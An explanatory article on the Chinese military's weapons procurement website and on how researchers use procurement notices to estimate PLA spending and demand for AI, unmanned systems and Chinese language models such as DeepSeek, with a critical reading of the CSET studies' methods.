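# The Chinese military's weapons procurement website and what researchers learn from it

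## What is the weapons portal, and who can see what on it?

The All-Army Weapons and Equipment Procurement Information Network (全军武器装备采购信息网, weain.mil.cn) is the website where China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), tells companies what equipment, parts and research it wants to buy. The PLA is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, the country's top military decision-making body, which Xi Jinping chairs. Purges have shrunk the commission from seven members in 2023 to two in 2026, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre.

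The weapons portal went online on 4 January 2015 under the General Armaments Department, which China had created in 1998 to buy the PLA's weapons. At launch it offered information on equipment needs, policies, procurement notices, enterprise lists and technology, according to *China launches website on military weaponry procurement* (2015) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Xi's reorganisation of the military dissolved the General Armaments Department in November 2015, and in January 2016 the new Equipment Development Department took over the portal along with weapons development and purchasing.

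Xi also signed two sets of equipment regulations in 2021. When the second set came into force that November, Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez noted in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* that very few details of it had emerged. Outsiders therefore know more about the notices than about the rules officers follow when writing them.

### The other procurement website

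News reports often confuse the weapons portal with an older site for general goods and services, which the PLA opened in October 2005 at plap.cn and later moved to plap.mil.cn. Lewis (2005), in *PLA Procurement Website*, reported that the older site's stated purpose was "integrity, fairness and openness" and quoted an officer of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, who hoped it would end backroom corruption. Visitors could lodge complaints online. Lewis considered the site a small step in a long effort to make Chinese defence procurement more rational and more like a market.

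Roughly speaking, military units use the general procurement site to buy food, building work and medical supplies, and the weapons portal to buy items such as radar components. English-language reports call both sites the PLA's "procurement website". Readers can be sure that a report means the weapons portal only if it gives the site's full name or address, and many reports give neither.

### Why a secretive military advertises

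When the portal opened, Qin Zhen, an editor at the Beijing magazine *Ordnance Knowledge*, said that "procurement information used to be confidential," according to IBTimes India's *China launches weapons procurement website*. As a result, a civilian firm with a useful product had little way of learning that the PLA wanted it.

That mattered because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military development. A study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of defence policy. Its main aim is to have the civilian economy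 help the PLA by passing on technology and competing for contracts. Officials now use the phrase less in public, though McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

The PLA's technical ambitions have added to the need. Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as moving from mechanization (modern vehicles and machinery) through informatization (networks and data) to intelligentization (AI and related technologies). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), another CSET study, reports that China's large state arms groups have struggled to develop what this last stage requires, so the PLA has turned increasingly to commercial suppliers.

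The state arms groups also faced little competition. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 Chinese policy paper available in English from CSET, argued that strong private firms would break industry monopolies and make equipment purchasing more effective. That May, the military tried out the approach at a forum, where it released about 200 procurement items to more than 100 private enterprises. Scores of cooperation agreements followed. Eight months later, the military put the same kind of list online through the portal. Qin thought private firms might beat the state groups on price and performance in smaller items such as computer chips, but did not expect them to build tanks or fighters, for which they lacked the experience. McFaul and colleagues describe the results of a decade of such reforms as mixed.

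The site was also meant to curb corruption, and Qin named reducing "personal influence" as one of its purposes. IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* reports that, shortly before the launch, investigators had accused General Xu Caihou, a former vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and other senior officers of corruption in the procurement of supplies. An officer who must publish a requirement has less room to steer the contract to a friend. The hope of less corruption was only partly borne out. Li Shangfu, who ran the Equipment Development Department from 2017, came under investigation in 2023.

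### Who can log in

At launch, the portal divided its users into visitors, registered users and certified users with different access permissions, according to ECNS's *PLA launches website for military equipment procurement* (2015). Private enterprises, military purchasing departments, state arms groups and military personnel could all register. ECNS did not say what each class could open. A reasonable guess is that visitors could read open notices and that classified ones required certification, since the PLA marks its notices by level of secrecy and firms need clearance for sensitive contracts.

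Clearance is separate from a login and more demanding to obtain. The 2014 policy paper lists four reviews for companies entering weapons work: a secrecy qualification, a quality-system certificate, a research and production licence, and a review of the firm as a contracted equipment manufacturer. Which of these a firm needed depended on how sensitive the contract was. The paper describes the procedures as cumbersome, the approval cycles as long and the systems as poorly connected. It calls for the military and civilian authorities to cut duplicate reviews and set up common offices to receive applications.

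The Equipment Development Department later began a trial to ease registration for contractors whose main business is civilian. In *China launches ‘deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors*, Grevatt placed the trial within China's five-year plan for 2021–25 and reported that the department would extend it if it worked. The trial dealt with a firm's status as a contractor rather than its portal account, and it is still unclear what a supplier must submit today to open a certified account or whether the three classes of 2015 remain unchanged.

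*China Launches Weapons Acquisition Website* (2015) reports that a US outlet could not open the site the day after its launch, though a cached copy loaded. One failed attempt so soon after launch is weak evidence that foreign access was limited, and clearer signs of limits come from later years.

### From requirement to award

Suppose a naval research institute needs a new housing for an underwater sensor. It may start with a requirement notice, which describes the need. An inquiry also asks suppliers for quotations. A bid solicitation opens a formal competition, usually with a tendering agency, a company that handles the bidding for the institute. Notices that describe what a buyer wants and invite suppliers to bid are also called requests for proposals (RFPs). All of these notices are evidence of demand, issued before any supplier has agreed to make the housing.

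If the competition succeeds, the institute publishes an award notice. An open notice can list the requesting unit, the intended end user, the budget, the tendering agency and the winner. If the institute considered only one supplier, it publishes a sole-source award instead. It may also issue a notice that modifies or annuls an earlier one. An award is evidence of a purchase, but it does not prove that the housing arrived, worked or went to sea.

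*Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), sorted 66,207 PLA procurement notices from 30 March to 1 December 2020 by type and secrecy level. The counts cover PLA procurement notices in general and are not a full count of those on the weapons portal. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

| Type of notice | Number | Share open to the public |
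|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 5,620 | 48% |
| Inquiry | 12,931 | 95% |
| Bid solicitation | 10,691 | 70% |
| Award after bidding | 17,239 | 87% |
| Sole-source award | 3,847 | 92% |
| Modification or annulment | 2,845 | 75% |
| Other | 13,034 | 52% |

About three-quarters of all the notices were open. The rest were labeled "confidential" or "secret", but researchers found them in published records, which suggests that outsiders could at least see that they existed. Just over half of the requirement notices were classified, compared with about one in eight of the awards that followed bidding. The PLA seems to guard information about what it lacks more closely than information about what it has bought, perhaps because an adversary can learn more from a gap in capability than from a purchase.

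Readers also can't expect to find every step of a given purchase. Awards after bidding outnumbered bid solicitations by more than 6,000 in the same eight months. Some of those competitions presumably opened before the period began, and others may have started with an inquiry.

State arms companies and their hundreds of subsidiaries issued most of the 18,354 public award notices that Fedasiuk and colleagues examined. The PLA's service branches issued only 3,726, and theatre commands and military research institutes issued the rest. Much of the "PLA procurement" in these records is therefore one part of the arms industry buying components from another.

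### How much the portal carries

The portal opened with about 350 items, including wheeled 4G base stations and composite materials. The General Armaments Department planned to publish new requirements on the first working days of January and July each year. Qin told the *Global Times* that the site listed only weapons parts, not major platforms such as fighters or main battle tanks.

The portal grew quickly, and by August 2016 it had more than 9,000 enterprises and institutions as users and had issued over 2,000 pieces of procurement information. That month, according to Xinhua's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016), the military used it to publish information on equipment research projects for the first time, listing over 800 projects with funding of 3.7 billion yuan ($557 million). The Equipment Development Department's procurement bureau and the armament departments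 of the Army and Navy supplied the list. More than 800 enterprises had also asked for further details at consultation points in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenyang, Shenzhen, Chongqing and Xi'an, which suggests that the web page served partly as an index to information that the military preferred to hand over in person.

The 2016 projects averaged at most about 4.6 million yuan (some $700,000) each, which is a research budget and far less than a weapons programme costs. Companies still have reasons to compete for such small contracts. McFaul and colleagues note that a firm that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only or sole-source work, where margins may be higher than in civilian markets, and that registered military suppliers receive subsidies and gain a better reputation.

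The portal has also carried technology in the other direction, from the military to civilian firms. In March 2017 China's defence patent office declassified 2,346 patents and published them there. It released another 4,038 in April 2018, in fields including materials, radar reconnaissance and satellite navigation. The portal continued to carry ordinary listings, such as October 2019 entries for a beanbag round for 10 mm pistols and a laser communication system.

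Qin's observation about major platforms holds fairly well for PLA notices more broadly. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024. Some smaller systems do appear. The public contracts of 2020 included complete CH-4 combat drones, along with toilet seats and ball bearings. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the largest programmes are probably classified. The Equipment Development Department bought its Su-35 fighters and S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia.

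### Bans and calls for tips

Suppliers can also check the procurement sites to learn who is no longer allowed to bid. According to SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*, the PLA keeps three lists of offenders: a private warning list for early concerns, a suspension list for confirmed but limited violations, and a public blacklist for serious offences. A blacklisting can last for life and extend to affiliated companies and executives. The research group Natto Thoughts identified at least 21 enforcement actions against Chinese cybersecurity firms between 2021 and 2026, all for misconduct in bidding rather than faulty products.

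Penalties can increase over time, as they did for Beijing TopSec Network Security. In 2024 the military suspended the company from work with certain services for three years over collusive bidding on an Army contract. Investigators then extended the suspension to every branch, and in January 2026 the authorities barred TopSec from military procurement for life. The PLA still depends heavily on such firms, and Natto Thoughts interprets the crackdown as an attempt to professionalise purchasing.

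Few of these penalties can be tied to the weapons portal with confidence. One exception is the disqualification of a tendering agency for mishandling procurement documents, which the Equipment Development Department announced on the portal in March 2024, according to Global Times' *Chinese international purchasing agency for military equipment has agency qualification revoked* (2024). The Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles, barred 74 bid evaluators and 116 suppliers in a few days around the start of September 2025. Wei's *China's rocket force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation* reports that those bans were announced on the "military procurement network", which most likely means the general procurement site.

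The military has also asked the public for information. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department called for reports of eight kinds of procurement violations going back to 2017, including leaks of secrets and unfair handling of bids. AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* describes a post on the messaging service WeChat and does not mention the portal. The starting year drew attention because Li Shangfu had become head of the department that year, as The Star's *China's military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption in air force* (2025) pointed out. Li, by then defence minister, came under investigation about a month after the call.

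Later calls for tips each covered a single military service. On 24 August 2026 the military asked for tips about procurement violations in the Rocket Force. The address in Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (2026) shows that the notice was on plap.mil.cn, the general procurement site. Reuters' *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force* (2026) attributed it to the military's "procurement portal", which could mean either site. The notice's scope is consistent with the general site, since it covered services, engineering projects, food supplies and medical equipment. It set a deadline of 30 November for tips and no limit on how old the violations could be.

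The Institute for the Study of War took the Rocket Force call as a sign that Beijing was dissatisfied with three years of purges in that force. That may be right, but the call may be closer to a routine audit than to a judgment on one service. It was the third such call on the site in two years, after one about the Cyberspace Force in August 2024, when that force was four months old, and one about the Air Force in December 2025, although the purges had touched the Air Force less than other services.

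## How do researchers turn procurement notices into evidence?

A single notice shows that one unit wanted or bought one thing. To draw conclusions about the PLA as a whole, researchers gather thousands of notices, pick out the relevant ones and count them. Fedasiuk and colleagues did this for eight months of 2020, and McFaul and colleagues for 2023 and 2024. Both teams worked mainly with award notices because they considered a contract better evidence than a speech or a journal article, since the buyer has committed money to it.

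Neither study names the websites that supplied its notices, even in the endnotes. Some of the notices McFaul and colleagues used probably came from the general procurement site. Their published keyword lists show that they had to filter out notices about hospitals, canteens and care for the elderly, which seem more likely to appear there than on the weapons portal. It is unclear how many notices in either study, if any, came from the weapons portal.

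### From 66,207 records to 343 contracts

The PLA had marked 14,024 of the 66,207 records from 2020 confidential and 2,270 secret, which leaves 49,913 public ones. The study's table gives the same total, but its text gives 49,493 and an appendix gives 45,868, without explanation. Fedasiuk and colleagues took 18,354 award notices for equipment from the public records. The table's rows add up to 18,573 public awards, but the difference is too small to affect the results much.

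They then searched the names of these contracts for 14 keywords, 13 in Chinese plus the English abbreviation "AI". They began with narrow phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and added broad ones such as "automatic", "prediction" and "learning" to miss fewer contracts. The search found 523 contracts, many of them irrelevant. "Learning" matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning, and "robot" matched contracts for ordinary factory machinery. They read through the matches and removed 180, which left 343.

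The researchers kept contracts for off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, and dropped those for drone wing parts and "intelligent welding systems". In this study, "AI-related" means roughly that the buyer described the item as intelligent, autonomous or unmanned and that it was not obviously unrelated to AI. A remotely piloted drone with no AI on board could qualify. The 343 contracts include one for a $1,300 "intelligent" alarm and one for switches that automatically protect optical-fibre lines, a task that does not need machine learning.

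To check whether their keywords had missed any AI contracts, the researchers used Elicit, a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3. They gave it the 523 labelled contracts as examples and had it search 1,000 rows of the original data. Elicit flagged a few more contracts, but none were about AI. This is mildly reassuring, though 1,000 rows is a small part of the data and every example the researchers gave Elicit contained one of the keywords.

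The authors also used Elicit to check how they had sorted the 343 contracts into seven applications, such as autonomous vehicles, and an "other" category. Elicit's results matched their labels in 50% of cases. One author then reviewed the disagreements, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, and agreement rose to 62%. The authors kept their own labels for the rest.

That is weak support. Vehicles made up 35% of the contracts, so a program that labelled everything "vehicle" would have matched the authors' labels about a third of the time. Part of the rise to 62% may also have come from the authors revising their labels towards Elicit's answers. But GPT-3 was crude by current standards and probably caused some of the disagreement. The counts by application are best treated as rough proportions.

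### The $1.6 billion estimate

Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. China last published a breakdown of its military budget for 2017, when equipment took 41%. The authors applied that share to the 2021 budget of $209 billion, which gives about $86 billion for equipment. They then multiplied by the AI share of public awards:

343 ÷ 18,354 ≈ 1.9%

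1.9% × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion

The weak point is the second line, which treats a share of contracts as a share of money. That works only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average contract for everything else in the equipment budget, including warships and fighters. Of the 343 AI contracts, 205 listed a price. These averaged about $240,000, and the largest was $3 million. At that average, all 343 would come to around $82 million over eight months, or about $125 million a year. Reaching $1.6 billion would take more than 6,000 such contracts a year. Over 90% of the estimate is therefore spending that does not appear in the sample.

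The authors call $1.6 billion a minimum, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and much AI spending goes to research rather than purchases. Both points are reasonable, but the classified budget also pays for many things unrelated to AI. If AI takes a smaller share of classified spending than of public contracts, the true figure could be below $1.6 billion. The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. Among the PLA's five service branches, 5% of public awards were AI-related, and using that share in the same calculation gives $4.3 billion.

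According to CSET's summary of the study, the PLA invests roughly as much in AI as the US military. The US estimates used are $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since the Chinese sample includes drones, the combined US range of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion is a better comparison. The study's estimate of Chinese spending is $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, with the upper figure taken from earlier CSET work on research budgets. On that basis China probably spent less, though the estimate may be too weak to support any comparison.

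A safer figure is the sum of the prices listed in the notices, about $49 million over eight months. (An endnote converts this to 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high.)

### A larger sample, sorted by a language model

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They left out medical systems and counted any award that may involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that may carry or support them, or data collection, processing or labelling. This broad definition includes virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems and smart manufacturing.

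The sorting had several steps:

1. A list of keywords picked out notices that might be relevant.
2. A longer set of keywords, some pointing towards AI and some away from it, classified each notice by its title.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini model judged each notice against the definition.
4. If the keywords and the model agreed, the researchers accepted the answer. If they disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

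This saves human effort for the difficult cases, but nobody looks at a notice when the keywords and the model make the same mistake. That could easily happen with ordinary simulation software, since "simulation" and "software" are both on the list of AI keywords. The researchers do not report how often the two methods disagreed. They also used the model to extract winners, bids and prices from the notices. They checked a subset by hand and describe the method as accurate, but give no error rate.

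The 2,090 awards with available prices totaled $535.5 million. They averaged about $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average. McFaul and colleagues did not try to estimate a total for the PLA from these figures.

To look for growth, they compared May to December of each year, because a set of notices from January to April 2023 was missing. The number of awards rose by 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, although the report gives the increase as 16%. Their value rose by 12.5%, to $183.2 million. They conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its buying of AI. That may well be right, but the PLA could also have published more of its contracts or used AI terms in more titles. The total number of awards in each year would help to settle this, but the study does not give it.

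The two studies used different keywords and definitions, so the difference between 343 awards in eight months of 2020 and 1,249 in eight months of 2024 does not show that AI purchasing more than tripled.

### Who wins the contracts?

McFaul and colleagues looked most closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. They sorted them into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not themselves report state ownership. The table gives the results. The two figures marked "about" were calculated from other numbers in the study.

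| Group | Repeat winners | Contracts won | Value of priced contracts | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| State-owned firms | about 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Nontraditional vendors make up nearly three-quarters of the organisations, win just under half of the contracts and receive about a quarter of the money. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned firms or research institutes with defence ties. These figures are compatible, but a writer can make China's arms industry look newly open or largely unchanged by choosing which ones to cite. Money seems the best guide to who equips the PLA, though more than a fifth of the contracts have no listed price.

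If a company named a parent organisation on its website, McFaul and colleagues credited its contracts to the parent. China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of military electronics, was credited with 90 contracts this way. The rule prevents one large group from being counted as dozens of small firms. It also moves state groups up the ranking while reducing their number among the winners. Merging subsidiaries with their parents reduced the total number of repeat winners from 439 to 338.

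Fedasiuk and colleagues appear to have counted subsidiaries separately, and contracts in their data look far more widely spread among suppliers. They found 273 suppliers for 331 contracts, and none won more than four. Of those suppliers, 166 (61%) were private companies. (The text describes this as 61% of contracts, but the number matches suppliers.) The figures of 61% private in 2020 and 72% nontraditional in 2023–24 don't show a trend, because the earlier one covers every known supplier, the later one covers only repeat winners, and the two teams tested ownership differently.

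The 2025 study also did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract each, which made up most of the winners. Many of them may be small private firms, in which case the study understates the number of newcomers.

McFaul and colleagues found another sign of competition in the bidding. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts where they appear as bidders, about the same rate as research institutions (61%) and state firms (63%). But a notice names at most three bidders, so many losing bids don't appear, and the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice. Both limits push the success rates up, so a newcomer's chances could be much worse.

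### What self-reported ownership can hide

McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves because Chinese ownership records are often hard to follow. They acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The most successful of these vendors, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. iFlytek executives ultimately benefited from the new ownership. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. iFlytek Digital still counts as nontraditional because it does not report being owned by a state firm or research institution.

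Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, is a similar case. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested heavily in it. Such a firm may be new and quick to adopt civilian technology, but it has close ties to the state. "Nontraditional" is therefore a reasonable label for how a company presents itself, but it doesn't show that the company is private or independent.

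According to CSET's summary of the study, it is unclear whether the military-civil fusion policy caused the pattern among suppliers. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* quotes a much stronger claim, that the data "leaves little doubt" that military-civil fusion is now "a reality". The data show that many companies without declared state ownership sell to the PLA, but not how many would have done so without the policy, because neither study has comparable figures from before the policy began.

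### What each kind of notice can prove

| Notice | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement or bid solicitation | What a unit wanted, often in more detail than an award gives | Whether anyone could supply it |
| Inquiry | That a buyer was asking for prices | Whether it went on to buy |
| Award after bidding | The winner, and often the price and some rivals | Delivery, performance and use |
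| Sole-source award | That the buyer chose one supplier without competition | Whether others could have done the work |
| Modification or annulment | That an earlier plan changed or fell through | Whether the buyer tried again |

Awards are best for learning about suppliers, and RFPs are best for learning what the PLA wants, which is why CSET turned to RFPs for its February 2026 study. According to its *Annual Report* (2026), CSET studies these records to assess what China will do before it does it. RFPs suit that aim better than awards, but many things a military asks for never enter service.

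Annulments are easy to overlook. Fedasiuk and colleagues do not describe checking whether a later notice modified or cancelled any of the 343 AI contracts.

### How far can the notices be trusted?

The biggest problem is that the PLA does not publish all its contracts. Both teams say that their samples are incomplete, and there is no way to measure how the missing contracts differ from the public ones. Base 311, the PLA unit chiefly responsible for psychological operations, does not appear in any of the public notices from 2020, which Fedasiuk and colleagues attribute to secrecy. A researcher who relied on the notices alone would conclude that the unit bought nothing. A small number of notices is therefore poor evidence that the PLA has little interest in an area, particularly a sensitive one such as command and control.

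The word "intelligent" causes a different kind of error, because it can make ordinary equipment look like AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not tell whether a vehicle sold as "intelligent" used machine learning. They tried to find out by checking what the winning companies advertise. Advertisements help show what a company can make, but the PLA may have bought a different product, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

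Fedasiuk and colleagues do not discuss whether the PLA could plant false notices to mislead foreign readers. Large-scale fakery seems unlikely, because Chinese companies rely on the same notices to find work and a firm named in a false award would know that it had won nothing. The researchers also matched some notices to press releases that the winners issued at the time, which is a useful check against invention, though a supplier's press release is not fully independent evidence. The PLA can more easily give a false impression by choosing which real contracts to publish, and these checks would not reveal that.

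A press release about winning a contract also doesn't prove that the goods arrived. Researchers need evidence of that from outside the procurement system. McFaul and colleagues, for example, cite research by the China Aerospace Studies Institute showing that the Rocket Force has flown Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. But most of the items in these notices are software, components or simulators, which leave no such public trace.

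## What AI and unmanned systems has the PLA asked for?

Of the 343 AI-related contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues identified in the 2020 sample, just over half were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles (121) or intelligence and surveillance (63). Another 38 were for maintenance and logistics, and 29 were for information and electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radios. The other 92 covered smaller applications or fitted none of the categories.

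The vehicles included a drone swarm for about $890,000, underwater vehicles and an autonomous tanker truck. Many such machines are "unmanned", which means only that nobody is on board. A person may still steer the vehicle by radio or program its route beforehand. A vehicle is autonomous to the extent that it chooses its own actions, such as how to get around an obstacle. Even a swarm can have very little autonomy, since the drones in a light show follow paths that someone wrote in advance. The number of contracts for truly autonomous vehicles is therefore probably well below 121.

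### The requests of 2023 and 2024

For their February 2026 study of more than 9,000 RFPs, Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate the documents into English and extract the main details. The researchers then read a large subset, going back to the Chinese text where it mattered. They looked for systems that collect information, pass it on or help commanders act on it, which the US military calls C5ISRT (command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting). They left most robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers.

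The authors also decided not to count the requests by technique or task, because some were too vague to classify and others fitted several categories. That was sensible, but it means that words such as "many" and "several" in the study reflect the authors' impressions. Readers therefore cannot use the study to show that the PLA wants submarine detection more than translation software. The authors quote requests without identifying them, partly because the documents are no longer online, so readers cannot check the quotations.

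Whether a request involves AI is sometimes unclear. Requests for maintaining secure networks seldom mentioned AI, and in the space requests, "algorithm" could mean ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers included doubtful cases.

### Helping commanders decide

Some units wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data, put world events on a map, and predict unrest or political tension. One buyer wanted several large models to work together on video, images, speech, text and code. Another wanted a system that would match intelligence from several sources to the location of a target.

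Probasco and colleagues think these tools particularly appeal to the PLA because its leaders distrust their officers' judgment. They also warn that if Beijing relies on software to interpret events, the United States may need new ways to send it signals in a crisis. That danger depends on commanders acting on the software's output, and researchers can't tell from a procurement request whether they do.

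### Finding ships, submarines and satellites

The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, determining its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's public requests for targeting AI concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment, for example from drone images.

Units asked for software to combine data from different sensors and track ships at sea. They also wanted AI to recognise vessels from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on targets and produce 3D images of small underwater objects. Many other requests were for data on the sea, including its background noise, salinity and temperature. Salinity and temperature affect how sound travels, and a navy that knows what a stretch of water normally sounds like has a better chance of noticing a submarine.

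Probasco and colleagues see this as part of an effort to counter American strengths, especially in submarines. That is plausible, but they assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer. The same data help with weather forecasting, fishing and safe navigation, and any navy needs to predict fog. Some of the work also looks like part of a routine research relationship. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) reports that the Institute of Atmospheric Physics, a civilian state institute, won 12 of 19 bids for military tenders, mainly in support of the PLA's former Strategic Support Force.

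PLA units wanted to calculate satellites' orbits, detect unusual movements and estimate what a satellite carries. Some wanted to use satellites in low orbits to observe those in higher ones. These capabilities could help the PLA attack satellites or protect its own. The wording makes the purpose harder to determine, because the Chinese term for "target detection" (目标检测) can also mean ordinary object detection.

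### Deepfakes and influence operations

One buyer asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Operators could search this library, replace people's faces or heads in videos, and generate new scenes with sound. Another buyer asked for four models to detect such fakes and three datasets to test them on. A further request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, which suggests that some of this technology is meant for use inside China.

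Other units wanted to study the people they might influence. One system would use a language model to gather information about targets across the internet. Another would map online social circles and simulate how opinions spread through them. These requests are surprisingly open for a secretive field, given that the PLA's main psychological operations unit did not appear in the public notices of 2020.

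### Guarding bases and networks

The security systems requested for military bases were more conventional. One buyer wanted over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another wanted storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. Units also asked for tools to recover deleted data from phones and to check payment records for signs of gambling. It is often unclear from the requests whether the people under surveillance are soldiers or civilians, though the gambling checks may be meant for soldiers, since gambling debts are a security risk in any army.

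For cyber defence, units asked for software to detect intruders, trace them to their source and lure them into decoy systems (honeypots). One buyer wanted to use AI to test encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, which Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages. That is possible, but the appearance of MISTY1 in one request is weak evidence for it.

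### How much autonomy?

The PLA asked for software that could manage more than 80 unmanned aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A small team could not steer 80 aircraft by hand, so each would probably have to fly itself most of the time. But it could do that by following a planned route while people chose the targets, so the figures are better evidence of the control system's capacity than of what the aircraft decide for themselves.

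Another buyer wanted a control system to support deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with feedback from people or other software. Units also asked for communications within mixed swarms of unmanned vehicles. Later requests named specific products. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a request for an unmanned-vehicle command system built around a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It also reports requests for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs, both commercial products.

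Other accounts combine several kinds of evidence. Taiwan News, summarising an October 2025 Reuters investigation, mentions robot dogs that work in packs and drone swarms that track targets on their own. Reuters drew on patents as well as tenders, and a patent shows only that someone described an idea. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an essay in which the CSET researchers write that the PLA is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, though requests alone cannot show that such testing is taking place.

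### Fast experiments or marginal projects?

Most of the 2023–24 requests had fairly small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting quickly, trying many ideas cheaply and expecting little of each. But marginal projects would also have small budgets and short deadlines, and the PLA may be keeping its more important programmes secret.

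Whether a request is an experiment or a routine purchase probably depends on its type. Requests for a satellite-tracking algorithm or a new deepfake detector look like experiments, and a contractor could deliver little more than a prototype in six months. Requests for base security systems look more like routine purchases. Their requirements were very similar, and a unit that orders 1,000 cameras is equipping a site. A short deadline for these requests probably means that the products already exist.

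Many buyers also required bidders to have operated for at least three years. This excludes start-ups, which is odd for a military looking for new ideas. Probasco and colleagues note that not every request included the rule, and cite requests for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. Those requests don't necessarily show that newer companies could bid, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and an older company could offer to install them.

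"Experimentation" is a fair description of many requests, but the study's further claim of "rapid iteration" remains unproven. Follow-up orders would be better evidence for it, since a unit whose experiment worked should later ask for more copies or a larger version. The study does not trace projects in this way.

### Requests for DeepSeek and Qwen

The February study's data end in December 2024, shortly before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. The PLA has since asked for several Chinese language models by name. Most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A military unit can therefore use one without the developer's help, on a network with no internet connection.

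McFaul and Bresnick give examples from 2025, and two committees of the US House of Representatives published more in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the committees' records. The table lists some requests from both sources.

| Date | Models | What the buyer wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network | IANS |
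| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range, where personnel practise attacks and defence | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on an offline network | IANS |
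| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | IANS |

Much of this is office work that a large company might also give to a language model. The cyber range is more clearly military, since the buyer wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases. It may belong to the same project as the March 2025 notice, so the two notices are weak evidence of separate programmes. The committees did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

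It is hard to tell how common these requests are. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the US think tank Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of requests naming DeepSeek over six months. Reuters found about a dozen in 2025. Cheung and Lau add that the PLA platform they used posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would make DeepSeek requests a tiny share. At that rate, the platform would publish more in three days than Fedasiuk and colleagues collected for eight months of 2020, so either the two collections cover very different things or the daily figure is wrong.

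Chinese military researchers also disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Cheung and Lau describe papers that praise its low computing needs and its potential for electronic warfare. But experts at a PLA artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms in the field. The more compact V3 reasons less well and sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. These problems are reasons to doubt that a request for a DeepSeek-controlled swarm will soon lead to a working one.

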